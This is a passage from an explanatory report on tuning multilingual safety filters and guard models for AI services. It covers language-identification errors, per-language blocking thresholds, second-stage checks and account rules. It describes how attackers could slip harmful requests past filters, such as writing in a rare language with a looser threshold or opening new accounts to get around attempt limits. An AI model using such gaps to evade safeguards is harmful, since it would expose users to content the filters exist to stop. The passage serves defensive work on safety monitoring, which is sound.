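Identifying languages is harder still in mixed text. When Ojo and colleagues took each tool's two most likely languages, the best result for any language pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. No tool found both languages in even 1% of the English–Hindi texts. Radoła and colleagues' improved method found exactly the right languages in 54% of mixed texts and 88% of single-language texts. Another setting raised the result on mixed texts to 67%, but the method then reported two languages almost every time and was right about only 4% of single-language texts.

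Better identification of mixed text is also slow. The setting that reached 54% took about a third of a second per sentence on a desktop computer, while *What Language is This?* (2026) reports well under a millisecond per text for ordinary tools.

Language identification errors can distort the thresholds. *What Language is This?* warns that text from common languages mislabelled as a rare language can outnumber genuine text in that language. In its test, about a third of the errors assigned text to groups of languages that held only 3.8% of the test lines, and most of these languages had little training data. Suppose a service receives 100 times as many requests in English as in a rare language X, and the software mistakes 1% of the English ones for X. Half of the text labelled X is then English. A threshold set on that text would in effect be pooled across the two languages, and the filter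 would block harmless X text nearly twice as often as intended.

### The strictest threshold among the plausible languages

When the software is unsure of a text's language, the filter can apply the lowest threshold among the plausible languages. A text that could be English or X would get the English threshold of 2, so harmful English text could not benefit from X's looser threshold. However, the filter would block 15.9% of the harmless X text that the software can't identify with confidence. That text would often be short, romanized or mixed, so this would most affect people who write informally.

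This rule doesn't help when an attacker writes text that is clearly in X, because the filter still uses X's threshold of 3. It also works only if the list of plausible languages includes the right one. In Radoła and colleagues' test, a list of every language that GlotLID gave a probability above 10% contained only about half of the languages in mixed texts. A longer list would be safer, but if it were long enough, nearly every short message would get the filter's strictest threshold.

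### A second check instead of a block

A low threshold does less damage if a text that exceeds it goes to a slower, more accurate check. In X, for example, the operator could send everything above 1.5 to a larger model. If that model wrongly blocked 5% of the harmless texts it received and missed 5% of the harmful ones, the combined results would be:

False positive rate = 30.9% × 5% = 1.5%

Miss rate = 6.7% + 93.3% × 5% = 11.3%

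Both rates are better than the 2.3% and 50% that X has with a threshold of 3. But the larger model would have to check 3,085 of every 10,000 harmless requests in X, and those users would wait longer for an answer. A similar check in English, with a threshold of 2, would delay only 228 of every 10,000.

Du and colleagues measured a comparable burden. In English, the models reached 95% accuracy with a threshold that left 15% of cases to another decision-maker. The same threshold gave 90% accuracy in Tamil, and restoring 95% required a new threshold that left 40% of cases to another decision-maker. These tests covered many kinds of question, not only safety.

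An operator who sends only a filter's low-confidence verdicts to a second check would overlook many errors in the languages that most need one. In Du and colleagues' safety tests, average accuracy was 4.3 points lower outside English than in English, but confidence was only 1.3 points lower. This mismatch was largest in Swahili, at 11.6 points. Checking a random sample of confident verdicts in each language would show how common these errors are.

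Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results give some support for using a larger model. They tested 19 guards that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe, changing only the language of the user's instruction. Every significant rise in missed attacks was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, whose detection rate fell by 7.4 percentage points when the instruction was in Amharic. Several guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters instead blocked more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. Frontier models' rates changed by at most about one point.

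However, the researchers left the agent's actions and the material it had read unchanged, so the test doesn't show that a large model can recognize harm described in Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts even when the researchers withheld the instruction, so its consistency isn't evidence that it reads Amharic well. The researchers did not test Claude Sonnet 5, another of the frontier models, in Swahili or Amharic.

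The second model should ideally be weak in different languages from the first. In Du and colleagues' test, models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. A filter and a second check both built on Qwen3.8 would probably make many of the same errors in Tamil.

### Stricter thresholds for the gravest harms

Blocking 660 more harmless requests to stop one more harmful one is hard to justify for insults, but it may be justified for help with a biological weapon. An operator could use the threshold of 1.5 in X only for requests about subjects like biological weapons. If 2% of harmless X requests concern those subjects, the filter would block about 285 of every 10,000 harmless X requests, compared with 3,085 if it used that threshold for all X requests.

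Most X speakers would notice little difference, but chemistry students, nurses and security researchers would notice one because the filter would still block 30.9% of harmless requests on their subjects. They are also the people most likely to have a legitimate reason to ask about those subjects. A second check would help them most, and a slow or expensive one would be more practical because only 2% of requests are involved.

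The approach depends on recognizing the subject in X, which may fail for the same reasons that recognizing harm does. Results from chat models suggest that grave harms need separate testing. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the kinds of request for which attacks succeeded most often included biochemical misuse, misuse of code, misinformation and digital crime. The harmful X examples needed to set the threshold would also be scarce and dangerous to produce.

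### Attempt limits and account history

A limit on attempts protects English much better than X. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three harmful requests gets past the filter is 1 − (1 − miss rate)³, which is 19% in English but 87.5% in X with a threshold of 3. An attacker who can open new accounts can also avoid the limit.

Account history lets an operator respond to a pattern of blocked requests instead of a single one, but false positives can also create such a pattern. Suppose a service suspends any account with at least three blocks in its last ten requests. If errors are independent, a harmless user of X has about a 1 in 800 chance of suspension at a false positive rate of 2.3%. With equal miss rates, the false positive rate is 30.9% and the chance of suspension is 64%. Real errors would cluster by subject, so a medical student would be at greater risk than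 someone who chats about football.

An operator might also treat a change of language as a warning sign. If 100 of 100,000 users are attackers, and 80% of attackers and 10% of other users switch languages, the rule flags 80 attackers and 9,990 others. More than 99% of those flagged are innocent, and many would be bilinguals, migrants and people who mix languages every day. The balanced training data in *HaloGuard 1.0* were meant to prevent bias against whole languages, and this rule would bring that bias back outside the filter.

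*What Language is This?* warns that better language identification could help someone suppress a community's speech or profile its members. An operator can use the detected language to choose a threshold without storing that language in the user's record.

Account rules are also safer if they count only blocks that a second check has confirmed. With the 1.5% false positive rate from the two-stage example, a harmless user of X would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of three confirmed blocks in ten requests.
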